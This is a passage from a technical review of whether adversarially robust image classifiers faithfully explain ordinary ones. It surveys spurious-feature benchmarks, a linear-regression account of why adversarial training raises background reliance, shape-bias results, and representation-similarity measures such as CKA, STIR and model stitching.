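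Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) also use no proxy in *SpurLens*. They object that the Salient ImageNet rankings found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes. They ask GPT-4 to list objects that often appear near the target object, then use an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each cue appears. The gap is the model's rate of "yes" answers on the top photographs minus its rate on the bottom ones. Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of photographs from unusual places, such as a warehouse.

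These gaps should be discounted somewhat, because the method reports the largest one among many candidate cues. As a baseline, Hosseini and colleagues took the largest gap from 16 random rankings. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's average gap was 20.4 points, against 10.6 for the random rankings. Moayeri and colleagues had built Hard ImageNet around strong spurious cues, but on its 15 classes Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points and the random one 5.3, so the method found almost nothing there.

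Two benchmarks also test the target models directly. HalluScope, from *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), uses questions about plausible but absent objects, such as a chair in a picture of a table, to check whether a model relies on which objects usually appear together. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) ranks 30 vision-language models by the cues they rely on. Reliance on context predicted false "yes" answers on COCO photographs even after allowing for a model's general tendency to agree. On DASH-B, a benchmark of hard photographs from the DASH search, the tendency to agree was the better predictor.

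However, Hosseini and colleagues ran two experiments with material that came from a robust network. In one, they showed four vision-language models the Spurious ImageNet photographs and asked whether the class object was present. As a control, they used 75 random ImageNet photographs per class.

| Model | False "yes", feature without object | False "yes", random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.1% |
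| Llama 3.2 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The rate is five to eleven times higher when the feature is there. None of these models was used to select the photographs, and none is an ImageNet classifier, so this is better evidence of transfer than the scores of the classifiers related to the selection panel. But the models gave the right answer for at least 87% of the photographs, so most of the photographs that fooled the ImageNet classifiers don't fool them. The control is also easy, because a random ImageNet photograph may show a truck or a teapot, which resembles a hummingbird far less than a red flower does. A model that merely confuses similar scenes would therefore produce a gap as well.

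The other experiment used Hard ImageNet's original rankings, which come from the spurious units of Salient ImageNet's robust network. Vision-language models recognised the object more often in the photographs that ranked highest for spurious cues, by 5.8 points for Qwen2-VL, 6.3 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.5 for LLaVA and 12.1 for Llama 3.2. GPT-4o-mini's gap is below its random yardstick of 9.1 points, and the gaps for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA are barely above theirs. But that yardstick is the best of 16 attempts, while this is a single ranking fixed in advance. A single random ranking would give a gap of zero on average, with a standard deviation of about two points over 15 classes of this size. The robust network's ranking therefore carries over to quite different kinds of model. As with the 89 classifiers, it is uncertain whether this is because the models rely on the same cues or because photographs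 without the usual background are harder to read.

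## How adversarial training changes what a model relies on

A robust network may rely more on the spurious features researchers find in it than the ordinary network it stands in for does. Scores on Spurious ImageNet suggested this but couldn't establish it. A cleaner comparison needs images in which people have marked the boundary between object and background without a network's help.

### Noise inside and outside a hand-drawn outline

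In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) introduced RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They merged the classes in pairs to match the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so that airliners and military planes both count as "plane". Paid workers outlined the object in each photograph and any of 18 attributes it had, such as wheels or floppy ears. To check the outlines, the researchers mixed in photographs they had already outlined themselves. On average, the workers' and researchers' outlines shared 74.5% of the area that either covered.

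The networks had learned different sets of classes, so the team froze each one and trained only a new final layer on RIVAL10's ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 99.10% of the test photographs correctly, and a robust one (ε = 3 in Euclidean length) classified 93.82% correctly. The test therefore compares the networks' frozen representations combined with new final layers.

As in the Salient ImageNet test, the team added random noise to either the object or everything outside it. They used seven noise strengths, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255, and drew the noise ten times at each strength.

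The study compared networks by their *relative foreground sensitivity* (RFS), which has the same formula as relative core sensitivity. It is accuracy with noise on the background minus accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy. Suppose one network is 80% accurate with noise on the background and 60% with noise on the object. Its average is 70%, and the largest possible gap at that average is 60 points (100% and 40%), so its RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A second network scores 95% and 85%. Its gap is 10 points and the largest possible gap at its 90% average is 20, so its RFS is 0.5. The second network resists noise better, and a larger share of its errors comes from noise on the object.

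Robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of all the groups tested, which included transformers and networks trained without labels. Their RFS was much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. Changing ε from 3 to 1 made little difference. Moayeri and colleagues got nearly the same results when they added noise of equal Euclidean length to the foreground and background.

They also painted the background grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR, a network trained without labels, lost the most accuracy. Retraining the final layer on photographs with grey backgrounds restored almost all of the transformers' accuracy, but did not restore accuracy for any of the ResNets, including the ordinary ones. Part of the robust networks' loss could come from the grey background being unlike anything in the training photographs, since robust networks are known to do badly on some altered pictures,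 such as those with low contrast.

In the RIVAL10 experiments, noise on the background did the most relative damage to the same few classes in most networks, notably ships and birds. The suspected cues were water and coasts for ships, and branches and feeders for birds. This fits the 89-network comparison, where different networks tended to have trouble with the same classes.

The team also used Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's gradients, and measured how much of the highlighted area lay on the object. The overlap was similar for all the networks, despite the large differences in RFS. Someone who saw that the heatmaps of a proxy and its target both covered the bird could therefore easily miss that the proxy depends much more on the branch.

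The attribute outlines also supported one reason for using robust networks, which is that people can correctly interpret some of their units. The team searched a robust ResNet-50 for the unit whose heatmaps best matched the outlined floppy ears of dogs. The heatmaps of the unit they found, unit 1448, also matched the ears well on test photographs not used in the search. A robust network can therefore have units that people interpret correctly and still rely on backgrounds more than an ordinary network does.

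### Why an attacker makes spurious features worth using

It is surprising that training against attacks increases reliance on backgrounds, because many researchers had blamed adversarial examples on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain the increase with linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Each example has a list of features X, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a number Y to predict. Y is a weighted sum of the core features plus a little noise. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core ones are known, so ordinary training with enough data gives them a weight of zero.

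Now let an attacker change X by up to ε before the model predicts. With weights θ, the attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, and can always move it in the direction that makes the error worse. The worst-case error is therefore the ordinary error plus ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives the loss that adversarial training minimises:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\left(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2=1-c_1^2,\quad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

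Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the error on unaltered examples, and p specifies the norm that limits the attacker's changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ2 norm is their Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. Training can lower the loss by reducing the error or by choosing weights with a smaller ℓq norm, and the second option makes spurious features useful.

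A case with two features shows how. Suppose a spurious feature always has the same value as a core feature. Putting all the weight on the core feature and splitting it equally between the two then give identical predictions on unaltered examples. What differs is how far an attacker can push them:

| Norm that limits the attacker | Norm of the weights that matters | All weight on the core feature (1, 0) | Weight split equally (½, ½) |
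|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, total change | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2, Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞, largest change | Sum of weights | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the weight forces an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker to spread a limited total change over more features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so splitting doesn't help. If the spurious feature is always twice as large as the core one, a weight of ½ on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions and reduces the sum of the weights to 0.5. The best choice against an ℓ∞ attacker is then to ignore the core feature entirely.

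In realistic cases the two features don't match perfectly, so moving weight to the spurious one raises the ordinary error. With a larger ε, the reduction in the adversarial penalty outweighs that increase. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi solved the problem numerically for two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of the squared weights on spurious features rose with ε. Under ℓ∞ attacks it rose only when they scaled the spurious features up. With ℓ1 attacks and a large ε, the share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which is 3/5 here, because the penalty pushes all the weights towards the same size. When the researchers weakened the spurious correlation in the test data, the performance of the model that used every feature fell more than that of a model trained on core features alone.

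They describe this as a proof that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features. The theorem gives the formula for the loss and shows that it has no false minima, which implies only that the best weights on spurious features may no longer be zero. The steady rise in reliance with ε comes from the numerical solutions. The setting is also simple, since the core and spurious features never share an input coordinate. This fits an object and its background reasonably well, but it fits a cue such as colour poorly, because colour is in the same pixels as the object.

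The argument is consistent with the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training left a classifier using only the one strong feature. Their task doesn't specify whether that feature is part of the object. In a photo of a duck, the fine texture of the feathers is a core feature that a small change can erase, while a wide stretch of water is a spurious feature that takes a large change to erase. Adversarial training discards fragile patterns, so it can leave a classifier relying on the water instead of the feathers.

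Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested the reverse prediction on CIFAR-10, that a robust spurious feature should make even an ordinary network harder to attack. They tinted most pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green. At the strongest setting, 19 pictures had the matching tint for every one that didn't. ResNet-18s trained in the ordinary way on strongly tinted pictures were more accurate on unattacked pictures than those trained with an uninformative tint. Under attack, this advantage was up to four times as large, as long as the test pictures kept the tint. The tint is artificial, but the result shows that some spurious features protect a network from attack.

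### Swapped backgrounds and photographs taken at home

To see whether real networks behave like the linear model, the same three researchers took ten robust ResNet-18s and ten robust ResNet-50s from a public collection. For each architecture, five networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks, with ε from 0.25 to 5, and five against ℓ∞ attacks, with ε from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The researchers compared these with an ordinary network of each architecture on five tests.

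| Test | What the test changes | Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks | Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Noise on or off a hand-outlined object | Less sensitive to the object, relative to the background | The same |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on or off regions located by a robust network | Less sensitive to core regions as ε rises | No such fall |
| ImageNet-9 | Objects pasted onto other backgrounds | 9 of 10 rely on the background more than ordinary networks | 5 of 10 |
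| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in people's homes | Larger relative loss of accuracy | Larger relative loss of accuracy |

ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and has several altered versions. One version puts each object, such as a fish, on the background of another picture from the same class. Another uses a background from any class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second is the *background gap*. Accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value for the ResNet-50 trained with ε = 5 in ℓ2, and by 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Pasted pictures look odd in both versions, so the effect of that oddness largely cancels out, unlike in tests that use noise or grey paint.

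In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background. The researchers froze each network, trained a new final layer on this set, and compared accuracy on test pictures with matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger for every ℓ2-trained network than for the ordinary network of the same architecture, and it grew almost steadily with ε. Training on this set rewards the new layer for using the background, so the gap measures how easily the layer can get background information from the network's representation. It provides less evidence about the original ImageNet classifier.

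ObjectNet contains photographs that workers took at home of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. Robust networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary ones did. The researchers attribute this to the backgrounds, but turning a chair upside down also changes how the chair itself looks, and ObjectNet doesn't separate the two causes.

Their control makes a general weakness less likely. On ImageNet-C, which blurs photographs or adds noise to the whole picture, robust and ordinary networks kept about the same share of their accuracy. The figures in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) are consistent with this. Dividing the ImageNet-C accuracies by the accuracies on unaltered images gives 54% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 55% for robust ones with ε of 3 and 5 in ℓ2, and 53% for one with ε of 8/255 in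 ℓ∞.

The Salient ImageNet-1M test is partly circular, because its masks mark the places where units of a robust ResNet-50 respond. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi had already reported from these masks that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. The masks probably favour robust networks, since the core regions are the parts of the object that a robust network uses, and any part that only ordinary networks use is counted as outside them. If so, the fall in core sensitivity among ℓ2-trained networks is real and may even be understated.

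But the formula gives lower scores to less accurate networks. Suppose two networks ignore the background completely and lose half their accuracy when noise covers the object. The first starts at 90% accuracy and scores 0.45/0.65, or 0.69. The second starts at 60% and scores 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, though both rely on the object to the same degree. This effect matters on the 1,000-class task, where robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. It matters far less on RIVAL10, where every network starts above 90%, so RIVAL10 is the more trustworthy of the two noise tests. The circularity affects only the 1,000-class test, because none of the other four tests used a robust network to locate the object.

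The ℓ∞ results are mixed. Five of the ten networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary network, as chance would give, and some had a smaller one. The linear model can explain why ℓ∞ training would leave reliance on the background unchanged, but not why it would reduce it, and Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi leave that open. For Salient ImageNet-1M, they suggest that the backgrounds are less robust than in RIVAL10 because, with 1,000 closely related classes, a small change can turn one class's background into another's.

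The size of the background gap differs between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks, which suggests that low accuracy alone does not cause the larger gaps. The networks come in pairs with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs (62.83% for the ResNet-50 with ε = 3 in ℓ2 and 63.86% for the one with ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞), so if low accuracy were the only cause, both kinds should show equally large gaps.

All twenty robust networks, however, came from one collection and one training recipe. Only the attack varied, so they are closer to a few experiments repeated at several attack strengths than to twenty independent ones. The comparison also uses only one ordinary network for each architecture, although ordinary networks vary considerably in how they use backgrounds. The researchers later added ten robust Wide ResNet-50s and one robust network (ℓ2, ε = 3) for each of five other designs, including VGG and DenseNet,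 and found the same overall pattern. The background gap of the Wide ResNet-50 with ε = 5 in ℓ2 was 50% larger than that of its ordinary counterpart.

### Shape and texture

Adversarial training also changes which properties of the object a network uses. The usual test uses *cue-conflict* pictures, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of clocks. A network's *shape bias* is the number of times it names the shape's class divided by the number of times it names either class. People have a shape bias of about 0.96.

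Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias for 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet. They also filtered photographs to keep only coarse structure, then divided each network's accuracy on the filtered photographs by its accuracy on the originals, averaging over four filter strengths.

| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Shape bias | Share of accuracy kept on coarse photographs |
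|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Robust, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 73.17% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Robust, ℓ2, ε = 3 | 62.83% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Robust, ℓ2, ε = 5 | 56.14% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Robust, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 54.53% | 0.72 | 0.78 |

When the ordinary network's answer matches either the shape or the texture in an image, it matches the texture 79% of the time. For the robust network with ε = 3, the perturbation size used in both Barlow and Salient ImageNet, the figure is 35%. The robust proxy and the ordinary network would therefore often give different answers for an image with the shape of a bear and the texture of a clock.

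Multiplying the last column by a network's accuracy on unaltered photographs gives its accuracy on the coarse ones. This is about 48% for both the ordinary network (0.63 × 76.15%) and the robust network with ε = 3 (0.76 × 62.83%). The ordinary network's 13-point lead on unaltered photographs comes from finer detail, which the robust network uses much less.

Newer ways of training ordinary networks have not brought their shape bias closer to that of robust ones. The best-performing recipe in the study reached 80.34% accuracy with a shape bias of 0.17, and another recipe had a shape bias of 0.13, the lowest in the study. Across all 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary test photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that this is a correlation, and that their adversarially trained networks are very similar to one another.

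A robust network is more like a person in its stronger shape bias but less like one in its greater reliance on backgrounds. Both changes could arise because adversarial training favours patterns that cover many pixels and are hard to erase, which would include the outline of a ship and the sea around it. None of these studies tested that directly. It would explain why a robust network's feature pictures look sensible to people, who recognise an outline or a horizon at once but have no name for most fine textures.

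### A false alarm for whoever debugs the target

Suppose a team wants to know why its ordinary classifier makes mistakes on container ships. The team examines a robust proxy and finds that a unit that responds to open water contributes heavily to the "container ship" score. A feature attack on that unit fills photographs with waves. The team concludes that its classifier uses the sea to recognise ships, so it collects several hundred photographs of ships in dry dock and retrains the classifier.

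Pasting a dry dock behind each ship and running both networks might have shown the proxy's accuracy falling from 65% to 40% and the classifier's from 85% to 82%. The explanation described the proxy correctly, and the background cue is real in the data, but the new photographs could recover only about three points of the classifier's accuracy. The classifier might instead be relying on the ribbed steel of the containers, and so give a loaded lorry the same label. The robust proxy relies less on texture, so examining it probably wouldn't reveal that fault.

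The water unit in Salient ImageNet was probably a false alarm of this kind for "black swan" and "American coot". For "drake" it pointed to a large effect, so a team can't dismiss every background cue found with a proxy. Changing the backgrounds in ImageNet-9 reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by about half as much, proportionally, as the ε = 5 network's. For an average class, then, the background probably matters to the ordinary model, but less than the proxy suggests.

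Such false alarms are easy to catch, because the cue is already known from the proxy, and 65 photographs per class were enough to separate the drake from the coot.

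## Comparing the internal representations of robust and ordinary networks

Pasting a dry dock behind each ship would have exposed the false alarm about container ships, but that test covers only one feature of one class. If a robust and an ordinary network had nearly the same internal representations, a team could apply what it learned from the proxy to the ordinary network without testing every feature. Several research groups have looked for this similarity by recording both networks' activations on the same pictures.

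### Comparing two layers with CKA

The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 1456 in one network has no particular connection to unit 1456 in another, and the two layers may not even have the same number of units. A comparison therefore has to cover whole layers. The most widely used measure is linear *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. To calculate it, researchers run the same pictures through both networks and write the activations as two tables, R and R′, with one row per picture and one column per unit. They subtract each column's mean and compute

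$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\;\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

The table R′ᵀR has one entry for each pairing of a unit in one network with a unit in the other. An entry is far from zero if the two units tend to rise and fall together across the pictures, or if one tends to rise when the other falls. The numerator adds up the squares of all these entries, and the denominator rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. (‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.)

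CKA also measures whether the two networks represent the same pictures as similar. For each pair of pictures, the dot product of a network's two representations measures how similar they are. CKA is 1 if these dot products are the same for both networks, apart from an overall scale.

### Why photographs inflate the score

If each network has only one unit, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two units. Suppose one network's unit responds to collars and the other's to muzzles. The test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of dogs. Of the dog photographs, 80 show both a collar and a muzzle, ten show only a collar and ten show only a muzzle. No other photograph shows either. The correlation between the units is 0.88, so CKA is 0.77. The score is high even though the units respond to different features, because most of the dog photographs show both.

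Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) showed in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* that this kind of overlap greatly inflates the measured similarity of real networks. To correct for it, they use *image inversion*, which is another name for Engstrom and colleagues' representation inversion. They start with a picture of a different class from the target and alter it so that it gains only the target's features that one of the two networks uses. They then compare both networks on the altered pictures.

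In the example, inverting a picture through the collar network adds a collar if the target has one, but doesn't add a muzzle. Muzzles appear only in pictures that started out as dogs. Those pictures have targets from other classes, so inversion removes their collars. Collars and muzzles no longer appear together, and CKA falls to about 0.01.

Jones and colleagues found that the average similarity score (CKA) between nine architectures was 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and much lower on inverted pictures. Similarity on inverted pictures rose as networks became more robust, even between different architectures. They concluded that robust networks tend towards the same representations whatever their design, an idea later called the *modified universality hypothesis*. If this is right, researchers can learn about all robust networks by studying one.

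However, the low scores for ordinary networks don't necessarily mean that these networks use different visible features. Pictures inverted through an ordinary network look almost the same as the starting pictures, so a second network responds mainly to the starting picture. The low score shows that the inversion's tiny changes don't affect the second network in the same way. Pictures inverted through a robust network visibly contain parts of the target, which most competent classifiers can recognise. Some of the increase in similarity with robustness may therefore come from more recognisable pictures rather than more similar networks.

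### The direction a proxy needs

Jones and colleagues describe the overlap between robust and ordinary networks as asymmetric, meaning that the result depends on which network is used to make the pictures. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed nearly the same measure at about the same time and published scores for both directions. They call it STIR, for similarity through inverted representations:

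$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big),\qquad m_1(X')\approx m_1(X)$$

Here X is a set of photographs, and X′ is a set of pictures that network m₁ represents in nearly the same way as the photographs. The procedure builds X′ from random pixels k times. The score measures how similar network m₂'s representations of the two sets are. It is close to 1 if pictures that are interchangeable for m₁ are also interchangeable for m₂.

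The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, some in the ordinary way and some adversarially with ε = 1 in Euclidean length. The last column of the table shows how often the two networks in a pair gave the reconstructed pictures the same label, which would happen about 10% of the time by chance. Where the table has two figures, the pair was tested in both directions.

| Network used to make the pictures | Network tested | CKA on photographs | STIR | Same label |
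|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Another ordinary one | 0.97 | 0.56, 0.61 | 35%, 52% |
| Robust | Another robust one | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 89%, 90% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

The third row is the relevant result for someone who relies on a proxy. The proxy's explanation lists features that the robust network uses, so a picture that keeps those features should produce a similar response in the ordinary network. The score of 0.51 shows that this happens to some extent. The two networks gave the same label to 56% of the pictures, slightly more often than two ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A robust network's pictures therefore produce the intended response in an ordinary network about as well as another ordinary network's pictures do.

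Still, the ordinary network gave a different label to 44% of the pictures, even though the robust network represents them almost exactly as it does the original photographs. This suggests that the ordinary network responds to patterns the robust network doesn't encode. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from the pictures being built from random pixels, which makes them look unlike anything in the training set.

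Ordinary networks could still use robust features, even though the fourth row looks much worse for proxies. Suppose an ordinary network computes c + 10n, where c is the strength of a dog's outline and n is the strength of a faint texture, while the robust network computes only c. For a photograph with c = 1 and n = 0.1, the ordinary network computes 2, half of which comes from the outline.

The search starts from a picture with neither feature and changes it until the ordinary network's number is 2 again. It follows that network's gradient, which is ten times steeper for the texture than for the outline, and ends at about c = 0.02 and n = 0.2. The robust network's number for this picture is 0.02 instead of 1, so the two networks seem to have almost nothing in common, even though the ordinary one uses the outline. A low score in this direction mostly reflects how sensitive an ordinary network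 is to tiny changes.

A high score in the third row wouldn't rule out false alarms either. Suppose the robust network used both the dog's outline and the water behind it, and the ordinary network used only the outline. Pictures that kept both features would produce the right response in the ordinary network, so the score would be high even though the ordinary network ignores the water. The score measures what the proxy leaves out, and finding features that only the proxy uses requires changing them and measuring the target's output, as the noise and background tests do.

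Two robust networks trained by the same method match each other far better, with scores of 0.93 and 0.94. Nanda and colleagues also compared adversarial training with TRADES and MART, two other robust training methods. The networks had similar accuracy, both normally and under attack, but for most pairs of methods their layers scored only about 0.5 against each other. When they deliberately searched for pictures that the first network represented alike and the second represented differently, the scores fell below 0.1 even for networks trained by the same method. So for any proxy, one can find pictures that it represents alike but that another robust network represents very differently.

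Another way to measure the overlap is to check whether perturbations made for one network also fool another. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon studied this for networks of different designs in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*.

### Differences from layer to layer

The STIR scores in the table come only from the penultimate layer. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compares every layer of a robust network with every layer of an ordinary one, using CKA on unaltered pictures. It uses CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. The two kinds of network had very low similarity, although they had the same architecture and training pictures.

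The robust and ordinary networks also differed in how similar their layers were to one another. In the ordinary networks, layers formed blocks, and representations were similar within a block but not outside it. In the robust networks, these blocks almost disappeared, and even layers far apart had similar representations. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a lack of specialisation. A larger ε weakened the blocks further, and making the network much wider did little to restore them.

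Defending against stronger attacks may use up more of a network's capacity. This agrees with Gorton and Lewis's finding that robust networks seem to pack fewer features into the same space. Networks trained without labels show the same effect. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023), adversarial training made distant layers more similar under every learning scheme tested.

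Early layers may differ less between the two kinds of network. Cianfarani and colleagues compared an ordinary network's representations of normal and adversarial pictures and found that they stayed similar through as much as the first third of the layers, but had almost no similarity by the last layer. The early layers of both robust and ordinary networks also settled within the first few rounds of training, and the researchers infer that these layers do similar work. Barlow and Salient ImageNet take their units from the penultimate layer, after adversarial changes have had most of the network to grow.

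CKA scores for early layers need careful interpretation, however. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes cases where CKA gives counterintuitive results. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) cites that paper for the finding that early layers can have a high CKA in networks that do very different things.

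### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Balogh and Jelasity used a test called *model stitching* to see whether one network can work with another's representation. They cut two trained networks, f and g, and connect the front of one to the back of the other:

$$h=g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$$

A picture goes through the first i layers of f, then a small connecting layer T, then the layers of g after layer j. T can only rescale, mix and shift the channels (the separate grids of numbers in a layer's output), in the same way at every position in the picture. Training adjusts only T. If the combined network is as accurate as the originals, these layers of g can use the output of the first i layers of f after a simple transformation.

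They tested this with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, cutting after each of the eight blocks in turn. They trained T either on normal images or with adversarial examples included, and measured accuracy on normal images and under AutoAttack.

| Front | Back | T trained on normal pictures | T trained with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Accuracy kept or improved; resistance to attack lost if the cut is in the first half | Accuracy and resistance both kept |
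| Ordinary | Robust | Accuracy kept; resistance lost unless the cut is in the first few blocks | Some resistance if the cut is in the first few blocks, none from the middle on |
| Robust | Ordinary | Accuracy kept; resistance kept only if the cut is near the output | Accuracy and resistance both kept if the cut is near the output; resistance lost and accuracy not fully recovered if it is in the first half |

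When T was trained on normal pictures, every combination was about as accurate as the original networks, wherever the cut was. An ordinary network's later layers can therefore classify pictures from a robust network's representation, which gives some support for using proxies. But the result could also come from T, because training can produce whatever translation makes the classification work.

This is a serious problem near the output. Balogh and Jelasity joined the front of a CIFAR-10 network to the last layers of a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained T on CIFAR-10. The combined network kept the first network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, although its last layers had learned only to tell digits apart. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that by the last few layers, a network's representation has separated the pictures into ten clusters, so T only has to match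 each cluster to one of the ten outputs.

Stitching near the output would succeed whether or not the two networks had similar features. Researchers take the proxy's units from the end of the network, where stitching therefore provides the least evidence about them. The middle layers, where, according to Balogh and Jelasity, robust and ordinary networks differ most, are a stricter test. Networks stitched there, with robust early layers and ordinary later layers, could not keep both accuracy and resistance to attack.

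A robust network whose last layers were replaced with those of an ordinary one could still be inverted into recognisable pictures, which may even have been clearer than the original robust network's. The property that makes a proxy readable thus seems to develop in its earlier layers, which a team can't swap into its own classifier without changing how the classifier works.

They also cut a robust network and joined it back together with a T trained for accuracy. For cuts at almost every layer, the resulting network was more accurate than the original but less resistant to attack. A layer as simple as T can't add much information, so the robust network's representation probably still contained useful but fragile patterns that its later layers had learned to give little weight. If so, a robust network's units may reflect some patterns that have little effect on its answers.

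Stitching can succeed despite the very low CKA scores of Cianfarani and colleagues because the two measures treat scale differently. Suppose two networks encode an outline c and a texture n, which vary independently and by the same amount. One stores them as (10c, n) and the other as (c, 10n). Their CKA is only 200/10,001, or about 0.02, because each network's representation varies mostly along a feature that barely affects the other's. Yet a layer like T could convert the first representation into the second exactly, by dividing the first number by 10 and multiplying the second by 10.

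Both networks can therefore contain information about collars even when their CKA is low. The feature may be prominent in the proxy but faint in the target, in which case someone who reads the proxy's most prominent units would overestimate its importance to the target.

### Using one robust network in place of another

The modified universality hypothesis implies that the choice of robust network hardly matters. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* by comparing networks of up to seven architectures trained on the same data with the same ε. They did not compare robust networks with ordinary ones, so their results show whether one robust proxy can replace another but not whether either can explain an ordinary network.

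They first checked whether the networks gave the same answers. On normal photographs, robust networks agreed with each other less often as ε increased, up to ε = 3 on ImageNet. Robust networks are also less accurate, which could lower agreement even if their reasons didn't diverge. If two networks made unrelated errors, a drop in each network's accuracy from 75% to 60% would reduce the share of photographs that both get right from 56% to 36%.

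Klabunde and colleagues show that differences in accuracy didn't force agreement to fall this far. They also calculated the lowest and highest agreement possible for each pair of networks given their accuracies, although they consider the lowest value unrealistic. Within that range, agreement rose with ε. The result is strong evidence that robust networks don't become interchangeable, but weak evidence that they become less alike.

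They then compared the penultimate layers with CKA and three other measures. One of these, Jaccard similarity, takes a picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network's representation and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If four of the ten are shared, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. Unlike CKA, it depends only on which pictures are close together.

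On ImageNet, representations generally became more similar as ε rose by all four measures, which supports Jones and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, similarity on normal photographs had no clear relation to ε, and only Jaccard similarity rose significantly. On inverted pictures, similarity rose with ε for all three datasets. Uneven training may partly explain the CIFAR-10 result, since the accuracy of the networks trained with ε = 1 ranged from 57% to 86%, and that difference alone could easily lead to different representations.

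*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that models become more similar when they share more training data or more of their task, especially in vision and classification. A robust proxy trained on the same images and labels as its target shares both, which is a reason to expect some similarity between the two models, but the finding doesn't show which features they share.

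On ImageNet, the robust networks had increasingly similar representations but still often gave different answers. To check whether the representations differed on the same photographs as the answers, Klabunde and colleagues separated the photographs on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. By the three measures that consider the whole layer, including CKA, representations were slightly more similar on the photographs with different answers. Jaccard similarity was lower for these photographs, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

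Only the last layer remained to be tested. They replaced it in each network trained with ε = 3 and trained only the new layer for 30 passes through the ImageNet training set. The networks lost some accuracy and resistance to attack. Although lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement, they agreed with each other more often than either the original robust networks or ordinary networks did. The exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18, which performed badly with its new last layer.

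Much of the disagreement between robust networks therefore seems to come from how they weight their features, while the features are more alike. Klabunde and colleagues suspect that the last layer had too little time to settle because the representation it had to adapt to became stable only late in training.

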